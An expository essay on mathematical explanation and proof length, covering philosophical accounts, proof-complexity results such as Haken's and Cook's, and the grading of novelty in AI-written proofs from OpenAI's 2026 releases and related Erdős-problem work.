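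A reader who knows the norm can use it for other results. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 7² + 4² and 8² + 1², because 13 is the norm of both 3 + 2*i* and 3 − 2*i*. Multiplying 2 + *i* by the first gives 4 + 7*i*, and multiplying it by the second gives 8 − *i*. Replacing *i* with the square root of −2 proves a similar theorem about numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² with no new calculation, while a reader who had only the identity would have to guess another one.

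But the norm proof is not shorter, at least for a reader who has never seen a Gaussian integer. The identity takes one line, while the norm proof requires a definition, a remark about symmetry and a lemma before the argument can start. This extra work is worthwhile only when the reader uses it to prove a second theorem.

### What makes a proof explanatory

In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property, one that sets an object in the theorem apart from similar objects. We should then be able to change the object and see how the theorem changes.

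One proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction counts prime factors. If the root were *a*/*b*, with *a* and *b* whole numbers, then *a*² would equal 2*b*². Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and squaring a number doubles how often each prime occurs. So 2 occurs an even number of times in *a*² and an odd number of times in 2*b*², and the two cannot be equal. The argument also works for 3 or 5. It should fail for 4, whose square root is a whole number, and it does, because 2 then occurs an even number of times on both sides.

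Steiner's definition works well here, but it leaves out proofs that mathematicians have offered as explanations. In *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* (2005), Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu examined a proof that Alfred Pringsheim gave to explain why a certain test for infinite sums works, and could not find a characterizing property in it.

Philip Kitcher looked at whole bodies of knowledge instead of single proofs. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), he argued that we explain facts by deriving as many of them as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. The school rules for divisibility are a small example. A number is a multiple of 9 exactly when the sum of its digits is, and the same rule works for 3. For 11, we add and subtract the digits in turn, so 2,728 gives 2 − 7 + 2 − 8 = −11 and is a multiple of 11. All three rules follow from one argument, which replaces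 10 with its remainder. That remainder is 1 when dividing by 3 or 9, and can be taken as −1 when dividing by 11.

Hafner and Mancosu found a serious difficulty for Kitcher too. Alfred Tarski discovered a mechanical procedure that decides every statement in the elementary algebra of the real numbers, so a single pattern of argument covers the whole subject, which is as unified as a subject can be. But the procedure usually requires a long calculation from which a person learns only the answer, and Hafner and Mancosu describe a specialist, Gregory Brumfiel, who preferred to avoid such methods. This matters for AI results because a general search program is also one method that proves many theorems.

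Marc Lange thinks that asking why a theorem is true makes sense only if something about the theorem stands out. In *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), he uses the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad. Take a row, a column or a diagonal, type its three digits, and then type them in reverse. The middle row gives 456654. There are 16 such numbers, and all of them are multiples of 37. Sixteen divisions prove this but make it look like a coincidence. The explanation is that the three digits are always evenly spaced. If they are *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*, the six-digit number is

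1,221 × (91*a* + 10*d*)

and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37. What stood out was that the 16 numbers have something in common, and the proof derives it from something else they have in common.

But different things stand out to different people. A reader who already knows the formula with 1,221 may find nothing remarkable about 37, so the proof has nothing to explain to that reader. Lange accepts that explanation depends on context, but an evaluator who wants a verdict on an AI's proof would have to decide which readers to consider when judging what is surprising.

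Jeremy Avigad's own account is easier to apply. He thinks understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, see how one might have found the proof, and find others like it. Number theorists say that Bernhard Riemann's definition of the complex zeta function made it possible, in 1896, to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. Avigad takes this to mean that the definition added to what mathematicians could do.

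Researchers in education often object that a student can carry out a procedure without understanding the concept behind it. Avigad replies that this view of abilities is too narrow, since they also include recognizing a problem as a case of a general theorem or seeing an analogy between two subjects. His reply is convincing, but someone with unlimited time could get by with casework, so an account of understanding based on abilities also needs a way to measure how hard they are to use. Avigad acknowledges that nobody has a good one. Psychologists count minutes and errors, logicians count steps, and computer scientists measure how difficulty grows over a whole family of problems, while historians usually want to know how much an idea simplified one proof.

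### Pigeons, holes and a new definition

Counting steps gives exact answers in very simple proof systems such as resolution, the basis of many programs that solve logic puzzles. Resolution works with clauses, which are lists of options, at least one of which must hold. Its only rule combines two clauses when one contains a statement and the other contains its negation. From "it is raining or the path is dry" and "it is not raining or the road is closed", the rule gives "the path is dry or the road is closed". To prove that a set of clauses is contradictory, a program keeps combining them until it reaches a clause with no options left.

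By the pigeonhole principle, *n* + 1 pigeons do not fit into *n* holes if each hole holds at most one pigeon. To prove this by resolution, we assume that they do fit and look for a contradiction. One clause for each pigeon lists the holes it might be in. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause rules out both pigeons being in that hole. Eleven pigeons and ten holes give 11 + 550 = 561 clauses.

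In *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985), Armin Haken, whose father Wolfgang had helped to prove the four-color theorem, showed that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with *n*. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later found a simpler argument for this. It first rewrites the clauses so that they mention only where pigeons are, not where they aren't, and then goes as follows:

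1. Every resolution proof of the principle contains at least one very long clause, which mentions a fixed share of all the possible pairs of a pigeon and a hole.
2. Some pair occurs in at least a tenth of the long clauses. Putting that pigeon in that hole makes all of those clauses true, so they drop out of the proof.
3. Repeating this eventually removes every long clause. If there were not exponentially many of them, most of the pigeons still have no hole at that point.
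4. What remains is a proof of the principle for those pigeons, and it has no long clause. By the first step, no such proof exists, so the original proof must have had exponentially many long clauses.

People find the principle obvious because they count, but resolution has no short way to state that there are more pigeons than holes.

Stephen Cook had already shown how to avoid the problem in *A Short Proof of the Pigeon Hole Principle Using Extended Resolution* (1976). Extended resolution adds one thing to resolution, the right to introduce a new statement as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Write old(*i*, *j*) for "pigeon *i* is in hole *j*". For the first *n* pigeons and the first *n* − 1 holes, Cook defined:

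new(*i*, *j*) = old(*i*, *j*), or both old(*i*, *n*) and old(*n* + 1, *j*)

In other words, if a pigeon is in the last hole, it moves to the last pigeon's hole, and the others stay where they are. Then we can ignore the last pigeon and the last hole.

We have to check that the new arrangement follows the rules. Every remaining pigeon has a hole, because a pigeon in the last hole moves to the hole the last pigeon had, which must be a different one. No two pigeons share a hole either. At most one pigeon moved, since the last hole held at most one, and the pigeons that stayed were already in different holes. If the pigeon that moved now shared a hole with another, that other pigeon would have shared it with the last pigeon before, which the rules forbid.

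So if *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes, *n* pigeons fit into *n* − 1. Repeating the definition reduces the problem to two pigeons in one hole, an immediate contradiction. The whole proof is about *n*⁴ long. Doubling the number of holes multiplies that length by about 16 but squares Haken's lower bound for resolution without definitions.

Cook's definition has what we want from an insight. It fits in a sentence, works for every *n*, and replaces a search through arrangements with a reason why a smaller case must also fail. Haken's theorem also proves that cleverer casework in resolution alone cannot replace the definition. Evaluators can rarely show that about an idea.

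### The chessboard as a problem for programs

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the chessboard without two corners as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in *Planar Tautologies Hard for Resolution* (2001) that resolution proofs for it grow exponentially with the side length of the board, as McCarthy had conjectured. The coloring argument relies on counting squares, and resolution is bad at counting.

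Programs have since produced short proofs using an argument that doesn't involve coloring, which Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere described in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019). If two dominoes lie side by side and fill a 2 by 2 block, turning both of them gives another covering of the same board. A program can therefore safely rule out one of the two positions, because any covering that uses it can be changed into one that doesn't. Ruling out enough local patterns in this way leaves very little to search. A formally verified checker accepted the resulting proofs. Like the coloring argument, this is an idea that a person can state, though someone who knew only the coloring argument would not have been looking for it.

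Randal Bryant and Heule used extended resolution in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021). Their program represents logical formulas as decision diagrams, which are like flow charts that store repeated parts only once, and it introduces a new definition for every node. For both the chessboard and the pigeons, the length of its proofs grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

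The program invents these definitions by a fixed recipe, and together they make the proof enormously shorter. But a typical one means only that some node in a diagram has the value "true", and nobody would want to remember it. So a shorter proof need not contain anything a reader would recognize as an insight. The recipe as a whole may still contain a useful idea, since the diagrams work on many other problems.

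### What happens without lemmas

In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that lemmas are never necessary in ordinary first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut, so his result is known as cut elimination. His procedure turns any proof that uses lemmas into one that doesn't. This is useful in theory, because a proof without cuts has a very simple structure, but it can be vastly longer than the original.

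Suppose 0 has some property, and whenever a number has the property, the next number has it too. To prove that 1,024 has the property, we could apply the rule 1,024 times. Or we could apply it twice to prove a lemma that whenever *x* has the property, *x* + 2 has it too. Using that lemma twice proves the same for *x* + 4, and so on. The tenth lemma covers *x* + 1,024. Each lemma takes two steps, so the proof takes 20 steps, plus one more to apply the last lemma to 0. With 20 lemmas, about 40 steps reach 1,048,576. Without the lemmas, we would have to copy each one's proof into every place that uses it, so each successive lemma's proof would be twice as long as the one before.

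In this example the growth is exponential. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed independently in 1979 that the length can grow far faster when the lemmas are more complicated statements. It can grow like the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, in which each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before.

Any text with few lemmas can therefore hide a short idea, and an AI system that proves the same fact again whenever it needs it will produce such a text. Mathematicians usually break their proofs into lemmas after finding them. Avigad compares this to refactoring, in which software engineers reorganize a working program without changing what it does. Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of a theorem about unique factorization, and Avigad learned a good deal from the changes between them. Lemmas also help with the limits of memory. Avigad compares a mathematician to a worker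 assembling a machine, who keeps a few parts on the table and fetches others from the shelves or the warehouse when needed.

### Measuring what a definition saves

These results suggest a test. Take a definition or lemma that might be the central idea of a proof, and see whether it shortens the proof and others like it. A fair version has four steps:

1. Fix the formal language and the library of earlier results that the proof may use.
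2. Write the proof with the candidate definition and without it, and make both versions as short as possible.
3. Count the definition itself, together with the proofs of the facts that make it useful.
4. Do the same for related theorems that played no part in choosing the definition.

The result is a number:

saving = total length without the definition − total length with it − cost of the definition

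For example, suppose the same 50-line argument occurs ten times in a proof, taking up 500 lines. If a lemma states it once and each use takes one line, the total is 60 lines, so the lemma saves 440. If the argument occurs only once, the lemma adds a line. Defining the norm of a Gaussian integer probably adds lines if we count only the theorem about two squares, and probably saves lines if we also count the theorems about *a*² + 2*b*² and its relatives. The fourth step is therefore the important one, and it also guards against definitions that only give one proof a shorter name.

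Researchers have tried a version of this on neural networks. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan (2025) interviewed Jason Gross, a developer of the proof assistant Coq, about the work. Gross and his colleagues trained small networks to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) compare the computation needed to check each proof with the accuracy it guarantees. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible list, so it gives the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. A trivial proof requires no computation but guarantees no accuracy. Anyone can get a result in between by running the network on some of the lists and counting the rest as mistakes, and the guaranteed accuracy then rises in proportion to the computation.

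Understanding how a network worked should have let the researchers get a better guarantee from a proof of the same length, and it did. But the guarantee is an imperfect measure of understanding. Using more of the network's structure did not always improve it, because small unexplained errors added up from one step to the next. A mostly correct explanation can therefore still give a short proof with a weak guarantee if the details it leaves out matter.

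### Proofs as programs, and mathematics as compression

Some mathematicians complained that the proofs in OpenAI's large release gave them no insight. Stan Letovsky, who wrote his doctoral thesis on program understanding in the 1980s, suggested that research on that subject could help. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he asks whether an equivalent proof that is easier to understand might exist close to the one the model found.

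The Curry–Howard correspondence makes this comparison more than a metaphor. A proof that A implies B corresponds to a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and Lean is a programming language built on this fact. A lemma then plays the same role as a subroutine, which other parts of a program can call by name.

For his thesis, Letovsky studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar code. He also wrote a system that searched a program for motifs, familiar patterns from a library, and replaced each one it found with something like a subroutine call. Running a program usually expands such calls, so he describes this as computation in reverse. He hoped the rewritten program would be shorter and easier to understand because it consisted of known parts. A motif is not always visible in the original code, so the system might first have to search for a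 way to rearrange the program to reveal it.

For proofs, he therefore measures comprehensibility by length relative to a shared library. If the library already defines a group, that definition does not count toward the length of a proof that mentions groups. New definitions can also shorten a proof by removing repetition, and he points out that an AI system may write longer proofs simply because it fails to introduce them. For example, rewriting the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis removed more than 99 percent of it.

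Letovsky also attributes part of the complaint about insight to people's tendency to deny that an achievement shows intelligence once a program can match it. But mathematicians made the same complaint about the proof of the four-color theorem in 1976, when hardly anyone was claiming that the computer was intelligent.

Letovsky's measure is based on minimum description length, a principle from statistics. It favors the theory that minimizes the combined length of the theory and the data described with its help. For mathematics, the theory is a library of definitions and lemmas, and the data are the proofs. Letovsky asks which library would compress all known mathematics the most. Our current library owes a lot to historical accident, though generations of mathematicians may have moved it in roughly the right direction.

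Aksenov and colleagues developed a theory of this type in *Compression is all you need* (March 2026), which Letovsky summarizes. In one of their models, interesting theorems are extremely rare among all possible theorems and differ from the rest by compressing the search for further proofs. If a lemma shortens the proofs of theorems that nobody has proved yet, it brings some of them within reach of a search with a fixed budget, as Cook's definition does for pigeonhole problems.

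In January 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that mathematicians' philosophies and analogies, which can seem mystical, may amount to compressing many ideas into a package that people can digest. But he was skeptical when Greg Burnham mentioned the slogans that intelligence is search or compression. Litt sees many ways to be good at mathematics, with little overlap in what different people can prove. If he is right, there may be no single best library, because a definition that shortens one mathematician's work could be of little use to another.

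### Where length misleads

The length of a proof depends on the language it is written in. Pigeonhole problems are hard for resolution but easy in a system that can add inequalities. Suppose there are *n* + 1 pigeons and *n* holes, and let a variable be 1 if a certain pigeon is in a certain hole and 0 if it is not. For each pigeon, the variables add up to at least 1, and for each hole they add up to at most 1. Adding over all the pigeons gives a total of at least *n* + 1, but adding over all the holes gives a total of at most *n*, so we reach a contradiction in two lines with no new definition. Even the chessboard coloring becomes a single sum in this language, with a plus sign for squares of one color and a minus sign for the other. Cook's definition therefore shortens the proof a great deal in resolution but hardly at all in a system that can add inequalities, and an evaluator who reports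 how much a definition shortens a proof has to report the language too.

A proof's length depends just as much on the library. The norm proof takes a line or two if the library already includes Gaussian integers but looks long otherwise, and someone who counted lines might attribute the extra length to the idea rather than to what the library lacks.

A short proof may also explain nothing. The counterexample to Euler's conjecture takes one line of arithmetic to check, and no definition could make that much shorter. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture also has a short check, but Terence Tao's explanation of why it works is longer and introduces several new objects. For results like these, the test has to apply to the search for the example, or for more examples, because the check is already short.

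A short proof that contains a good idea may still not be the most explanatory proof. Cook's proof goes from each case to the next smaller one, which is mathematical induction run backwards. Lange argued in 2009 that inductions generally do not explain. An induction could start from 5 instead of 1 and work in both directions, so if inductions did explain, the truth for 1 and the truth for 5 would each help explain the other. Many people would accept that the counting proof explains the pigeonhole principle better than Cook's does, though they may disagree about Lange's argument.

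Very short proofs can be unreadable, just as very short code can. The readable edition of the rewritten Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one. Examples, repetition and remarks about where the argument is going can make a text more readable, but they also make it longer. Letovsky himself suggests that comprehensibility and insight may need to be separated.

The idea in a long proof, on the other hand, may take up only a small part of the text. In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao observes that AI-written proofs are often long on routine steps, with the new and interesting part in one subsection. He adds that better prompting can correct some of this, but people often stop once they have a solution and perhaps a Lean check. The length of such a proof mostly reflects the routine steps, so it would be more informative to remove everything a specialist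 or an automated tool could fill in, then apply the test to what is left.

Failing to find a definition that shortens a proof is weak evidence that none exists, because people may not have thought of the right one yet. Checking every shorter text is impractical, and theory offers little help. Haken's lower bound covers only resolution without definitions, and for decades after Cook's paper, nobody could name a family of true statements that provably needs exponentially long proofs when definitions are allowed. The ten pages of calculation that Litt described would have looked like a grind on this test until people found the conceptual reason.

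## Whether the idea is new or recombined

A lemma that makes a proof much shorter may have been in textbooks for decades. To learn whether an AI system's main idea is new, someone has to look for prior art, which is earlier published work that contains the idea or a similar one. Often the proof turns out to recombine known ideas, either by joining them or by applying them in a new setting.

The procedure is to isolate the key step, search for the most similar earlier steps, and grade how much it differs from them. Most of any proof is standard, so comparing whole papers would mostly compare their standard parts. The search also has to cover other fields, where the same step may have a different name.

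### Grading OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, organized into 372 families of related problems. The bound of 9/4 on the matrix multiplication exponent was among them. Xie applied the procedure to 38 of the families. Claude Fable 5.1 read each family, usually picked out up to three devices (lemmas, constructions or ways of arranging a proof), traced them through the argument and compared them with earlier work. Each device then received one of four grades:

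- **New:** the comparison found no precedent, even if the parts are classical.
- **New combination:** the ingredients are established, but joining or applying them in this way appears to be new.
- **Incremental:** the device refines or varies a known technique.
- **Unclear:** the text and the comparisons don't support a definite grade.

One device graded as new comes from OpenAI's manuscript on coloring every point of the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same color. Seven colors are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points, and the manuscript, which has a Lean proof, rules out five. A coloring is measurable if the set of points of each color has a well-defined area, which lets mathematicians work with areas and averages. Some colorings are too scattered for this, and mathematicians had treated the general and measurable cases as separate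 problems with possibly different answers. The new device is a proof that if any coloring with *k* colors exists, so does a measurable one in which almost no points 1 apart match. It is therefore enough to rule out five colors in the measurable case.

The proof that Thompson's group *F* is not amenable relies on a 1983 theorem by Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld. The group consists of certain ways to stretch and squeeze the interval from 0 to 1, and it would be amenable if there were a fair way of averaging over all of them. Ross Geoghegan asked in 1979 whether it was. Any continuous map of an ordinary ball into itself leaves some point where it is. Benyamini and Sternfeld showed that this fails in infinitely many dimensions, where a map *f* can move every point by at least a fixed distance without stretching distances by more than a fixed factor. The five-page proof assigns a point of an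 infinite-dimensional ball to each way of cutting up the interval, by applying *f* to the average of the points assigned to the parts. If *F* were amenable, the averages at successive levels would nearly agree, so *f* would hardly move them, which is impossible. Xie's label is "new use; leaning new", and many of the other labels are similarly mixed.

OpenAI's manuscript on Naimark's problem, which concerns algebras of operators, more plainly combines existing ideas. Charles Akemann and Nik Weaver had answered the problem in 2004 using an extra axiom of set theory. The manuscript avoids the axiom by using a known construction to merge exactly two classes of representations at a time, and other researchers had already asked for a tool that does this. Tanaka posted a proof of the same theorem two days before the date on the manuscript, which acknowledges that proof.

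Xie gives a grade of incremental to an argument that a fluid under an outside force can carry out any computation. In this argument, a marked particle reaches a certain region exactly when a program halts. One can choose a smooth flow first, substitute it into the Navier-Stokes equations, and define the force as whatever is left over. The equations then hold automatically, although the force still needs to have the promised properties. The flow follows older methods for storing a computer's memory in the positions of points.

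The Kervaire invariant problem at the prime three concerns maps between high-dimensional spheres. In the entry for this problem, Xie leaves open whether one device, which depends on exhaustive tables of calculations, is a combination or "unclear". In a text like this, it is hard even to identify the key step.

### Old theorems in new settings, and missing citations

One recurring pattern that Xie reports is the use of an established theorem in an unfamiliar field. In 2009 Mark Braverman proved that circuits with few layers cannot tell fully random bits from bits that are random only when examined in small enough groups. One of the manuscripts uses this theorem in number theory to compare the remainders of whole numbers with independent random draws. In the comparison, Xie found no earlier use of the theorem in arithmetic.

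Xie also found closely related work that the manuscripts do not cite. One manuscript, about fast charged particles, bounds the total push on a particle over a short time instead of the force at each moment. Cheverry and Ibrahim had published a related idea in 2025. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times, but the manuscript never mentions them. Such a summary can be a better guide to prior art than the bibliography, but OpenAI released only ten.

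The grades are provisional, and no independent expert has validated them. For some families, the model compared the devices only with papers it retrieved directly and with what it already knew. Xie notes that it could have missed a device in a Russian paper from the 1980s. Such gaps make ideas look newer than they are, so "combination" is a safer verdict than "new" because readers can check it against the earlier devices that the search found. The sample is also a poor guide to the whole release, because Xie chose prominent problems and did not systematically examine the families that improve existing bounds, where one would expect more incremental work.

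### Erdős problem 1196

In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of Erdős problem 1196 and got back a proof. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is larger than *x*, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a* is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as *x* grows. Jared Lichtman had proved the best upper bound before Price's attempt, about 1.399.

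*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) developed the model's proof into a general method. The method starts with a number, divides it by one of its factors, and repeats this with the result until it reaches 1. Each number in this chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set contains at most one of them. If the factors are chosen at random, the chain's chances of containing each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1.

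David Lubell had used random chains for a related problem in 1966. For example, a chain can start at 30 and divide by a random prime factor at each step. It goes through 6, 10 or 15 and then through 2, 3 or 5, with probability 1/3 for each number. No member of a primitive set divides another, so the chain can contain at most one member. A primitive set made up of these six numbers can therefore have at most three members.

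Problem 1196 needs different probabilities. The new chain divides a number *n* by one of its prime-power factors, and each power of a prime *p* has probability log *p*/log *n*. For 12, the probabilities are 28 percent for dividing by 2, 28 percent for 4 and 44 percent for 3. They add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12, and the corresponding sum equals log *n* for every whole number *n* above 1.

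Many such chains together can be pictured as a flow running down from each number to its divisors. With these probabilities, the flow through each large *n* can be almost exactly 1/(*n* log *n*), the quantity in the conjecture. The total flow from numbers above *x* to numbers below it is about 1. No part of the flow passes through two members of a primitive set, so the total flow through the set is at most about 1, which is the bound in the conjecture.

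In hindsight, much of the earlier work had implicitly used a chain with no randomness, which always divides by the largest prime factor. From 12 it goes to 4, 2 and 1. A version of the conjecture adapted to that chain is false by a factor of about 1.78, which helps explain why a different chain was worth trying. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability theory. The model worked with the original statement, though Terence Tao says that its solution implicitly linked the numbers to probability. Lichtman, whose own record the proof beat, compared it to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

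The identity for log *n* is in textbooks, and random chains date from 1966. A general duality theorem even implies that if a limit of this kind is true, some random choice of chains proves it. Only the right probabilities were missing, so the proof would probably be a new combination on Xie's scale, but nobody had managed to choose those probabilities before.

### The planar unit distance conjecture

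In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of *n* points in the plane has essentially more pairs exactly 1 apart than a square grid. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point in a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, counting every choice of sign and order. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts these 16 points at distance 1. Using 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 instead gives 32 points at distance 1. By including more primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, Erdős got more pairs than any fixed multiple of *n*, but fewer than any fixed power of *n* above the first. The best known upper limit for any arrangement, *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

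An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof and comments by nine mathematicians.

The grid consists of the Gaussian integers, which connect it to algebraic number theory. The prime 5 splits into two factors there, 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*, and 13 and 17 also split into two. Each neighbor corresponds to a choice of one factor from each pair, so every additional prime doubles the number of neighbors. Other number fields contain the roots of other equations, and a field's degree is the number of independent components in each of its numbers. In a field of high degree, a single prime can split into many factors.

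The natural way to generalize the grid is to fix another field and use more and more primes, as Erdős did. Will Sawin explains that this gives the same growth as the grid for any fixed field, so people who tried it would have had no reason to think the field mattered. The model instead kept the primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow.

A number in one of these fields has *f* complex coordinates, where *f* is half the degree. The construction takes a collection of numbers whose coordinates are all within a fixed distance of zero, and uses one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. In the fields the model chose, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to one in the collection moves every coordinate by a distance of exactly 1, including the one used as the point, so the result is often still in the collection.

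Suppose there are at most *C*^*f* points, with an average of at least *K*^*f* neighbors each, where *C* and *K* are constants and *K* is above 1. The average number of neighbors is then at least

*n*^(log *K* / log *C*)

This is a fixed power of *n*, so the conjecture is false. The difficulty is keeping *K* above 1. Some choices of factors don't correspond to an actual number in the field, and the available numbers may become scarcer as the degree grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of fields in which these losses stay limited, and the number of possible choices can then outweigh them.

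The model's proof used several primes. Sawin noticed that one is enough, and the published example uses 101. That version gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin later reached 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

Alon and colleagues credit much of the argument to older ideas, at least in retrospect. Others had used the same towers to build codes and to pack spheres. Those problems already involve many dimensions, so it was natural to take points from high-dimensional lattices. The new step was to let the degree grow in a problem about the plane. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes only two earlier results, one of them from Golod and Shafarevich's work. A separate formalization assumes the same two. Formalizing a proof can thus show exactly which theorems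 it borrows, but not which ideas.

The nine mathematicians differ on how much originality the proof needed. Arul Shankar credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he saw that the construction naturally generalizes the grid. He thinks people missed it because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know enough class field theory to finish. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. But without that proof, nobody had a reason to assemble such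 a group.

Timothy Gowers proposes roughly measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For the unit distance paper, the hint "look for a counterexample" conveys one bit of information, or more if almost everyone believes the conjecture. The next hint would be to generalize the grid. Sawin suggested another, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers speculates that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of distinct distances, which needed several surprising ideas. He also says he would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals* without hesitation.

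### Combining, exploring and transforming

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* and later work. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone compares an atom to the solar system. Exploring means working within accepted rules and finding something nobody had noticed. Transforming changes the rules, which makes new ideas possible. One of Boden's examples is non-Euclidean geometry, which drops Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

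The proof about Thompson's group is a clear case of combining. The unit distance construction is mostly a case of exploring, because it is based on number fields, as earlier constructions were, but is of a kind that experts had avoided. It is also a case of combining, since it uses towers of fields in plane geometry.

Problem 1196 could be classified as exploration or as transformation. If the space of ideas consists of all random chains of divisors, the model explored it and found better probabilities. If the space is limited to what specialists did, which was to remove the largest prime factor each time, the model dropped that rule, which is a small transformation. Because the classification depends on how we describe the space, it is more useful for describing what changed than for ranking results.

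None of these cases is a transformation on the scale of non-Euclidean geometry. Xie found no new foundational theory, conjecture, or category of object comparable to those that have reorganized parts of algebraic geometry. In May, François Charton of the startup AxiomMath said that building theories was "completely out of reach right now", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). This may partly reflect what people ask for, because a system given a stated problem is unlikely to return a theory.

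### Can a recombination be an insight?

Many admired human proofs use only ingredients that were already known, so they would also fail the standard some people use to discount AI proofs. Daniel Litt compares the unit distance proof to Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a short and clever solution to a well-known problem. Huang had to show that if we choose more than half the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, some chosen corner has at least √*n* chosen neighbors.

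Huang wrote the *n*-dimensional cube as a table with a row and a column for each corner, and put 1 or −1 where two corners are neighbors and 0 elsewhere. With the right signs, multiplying the table by itself gives *n* times the identity matrix. Half of its eigenvalues are then √*n* and half are −√*n*. By a classical theorem, any part of the table that keeps more than half the corners still has an eigenvalue of at least √*n*. No eigenvalue can be larger than the most neighbors any corner has in that part, so some corner has at least √*n* neighbors there. Eigenvalues, the classical theorem and tables with signs were all familiar, and Huang's contribution was to see that they fit this problem.

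Finding such a fit can be very hard. Someone who knows 10,000 results can form about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them useless. Finding the right pair by blind trial would take about 25 million attempts on average, so picking it immediately takes about 25 bits of guidance. These figures leave out the work of checking whether a pair is useful, which may take weeks.

In the unit distance problem, though, choosing the connection may not have been the main obstacle. Tsimerman had thought of the crucial change but had not pursued it. The model quickly tried a vast range of constructions and became methodical when it reached one that worked. Trying many long shots is close to grinding, but the resulting proof still contains an insight. People can state the idea "keep the primes fixed and let the degree grow" and try it on other problems, regardless of who found its ingredients.

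The objection is stronger when the existing ideas already nearly fit together. One of the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 is that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he and his colleagues traced its ideas to those papers. Andreas Thom, a coauthor of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". A step can be both if it is easy for people who have read the two papers but none of them had taken it.

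### What the model may have read

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about Erdős problem 339, which Bloom's website listed as open. ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

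These searches were useful, but they also show that a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solved Erdős problem 1089, though its author had not realized this. Anyone checking whether a new proof was original would have had to find the same remark. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", mostly by searching the literature.

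Even experts who write up a result can miss its sources. Another of OpenAI's August results improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill space in very high dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says the result's central argument first appeared in a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and he accuses OpenAI of misconduct. OpenAI had said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade, but later corrected the claim. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's system generated the arguments, and that its staff, who helped prepare the manuscripts, take responsibility for their correctness.

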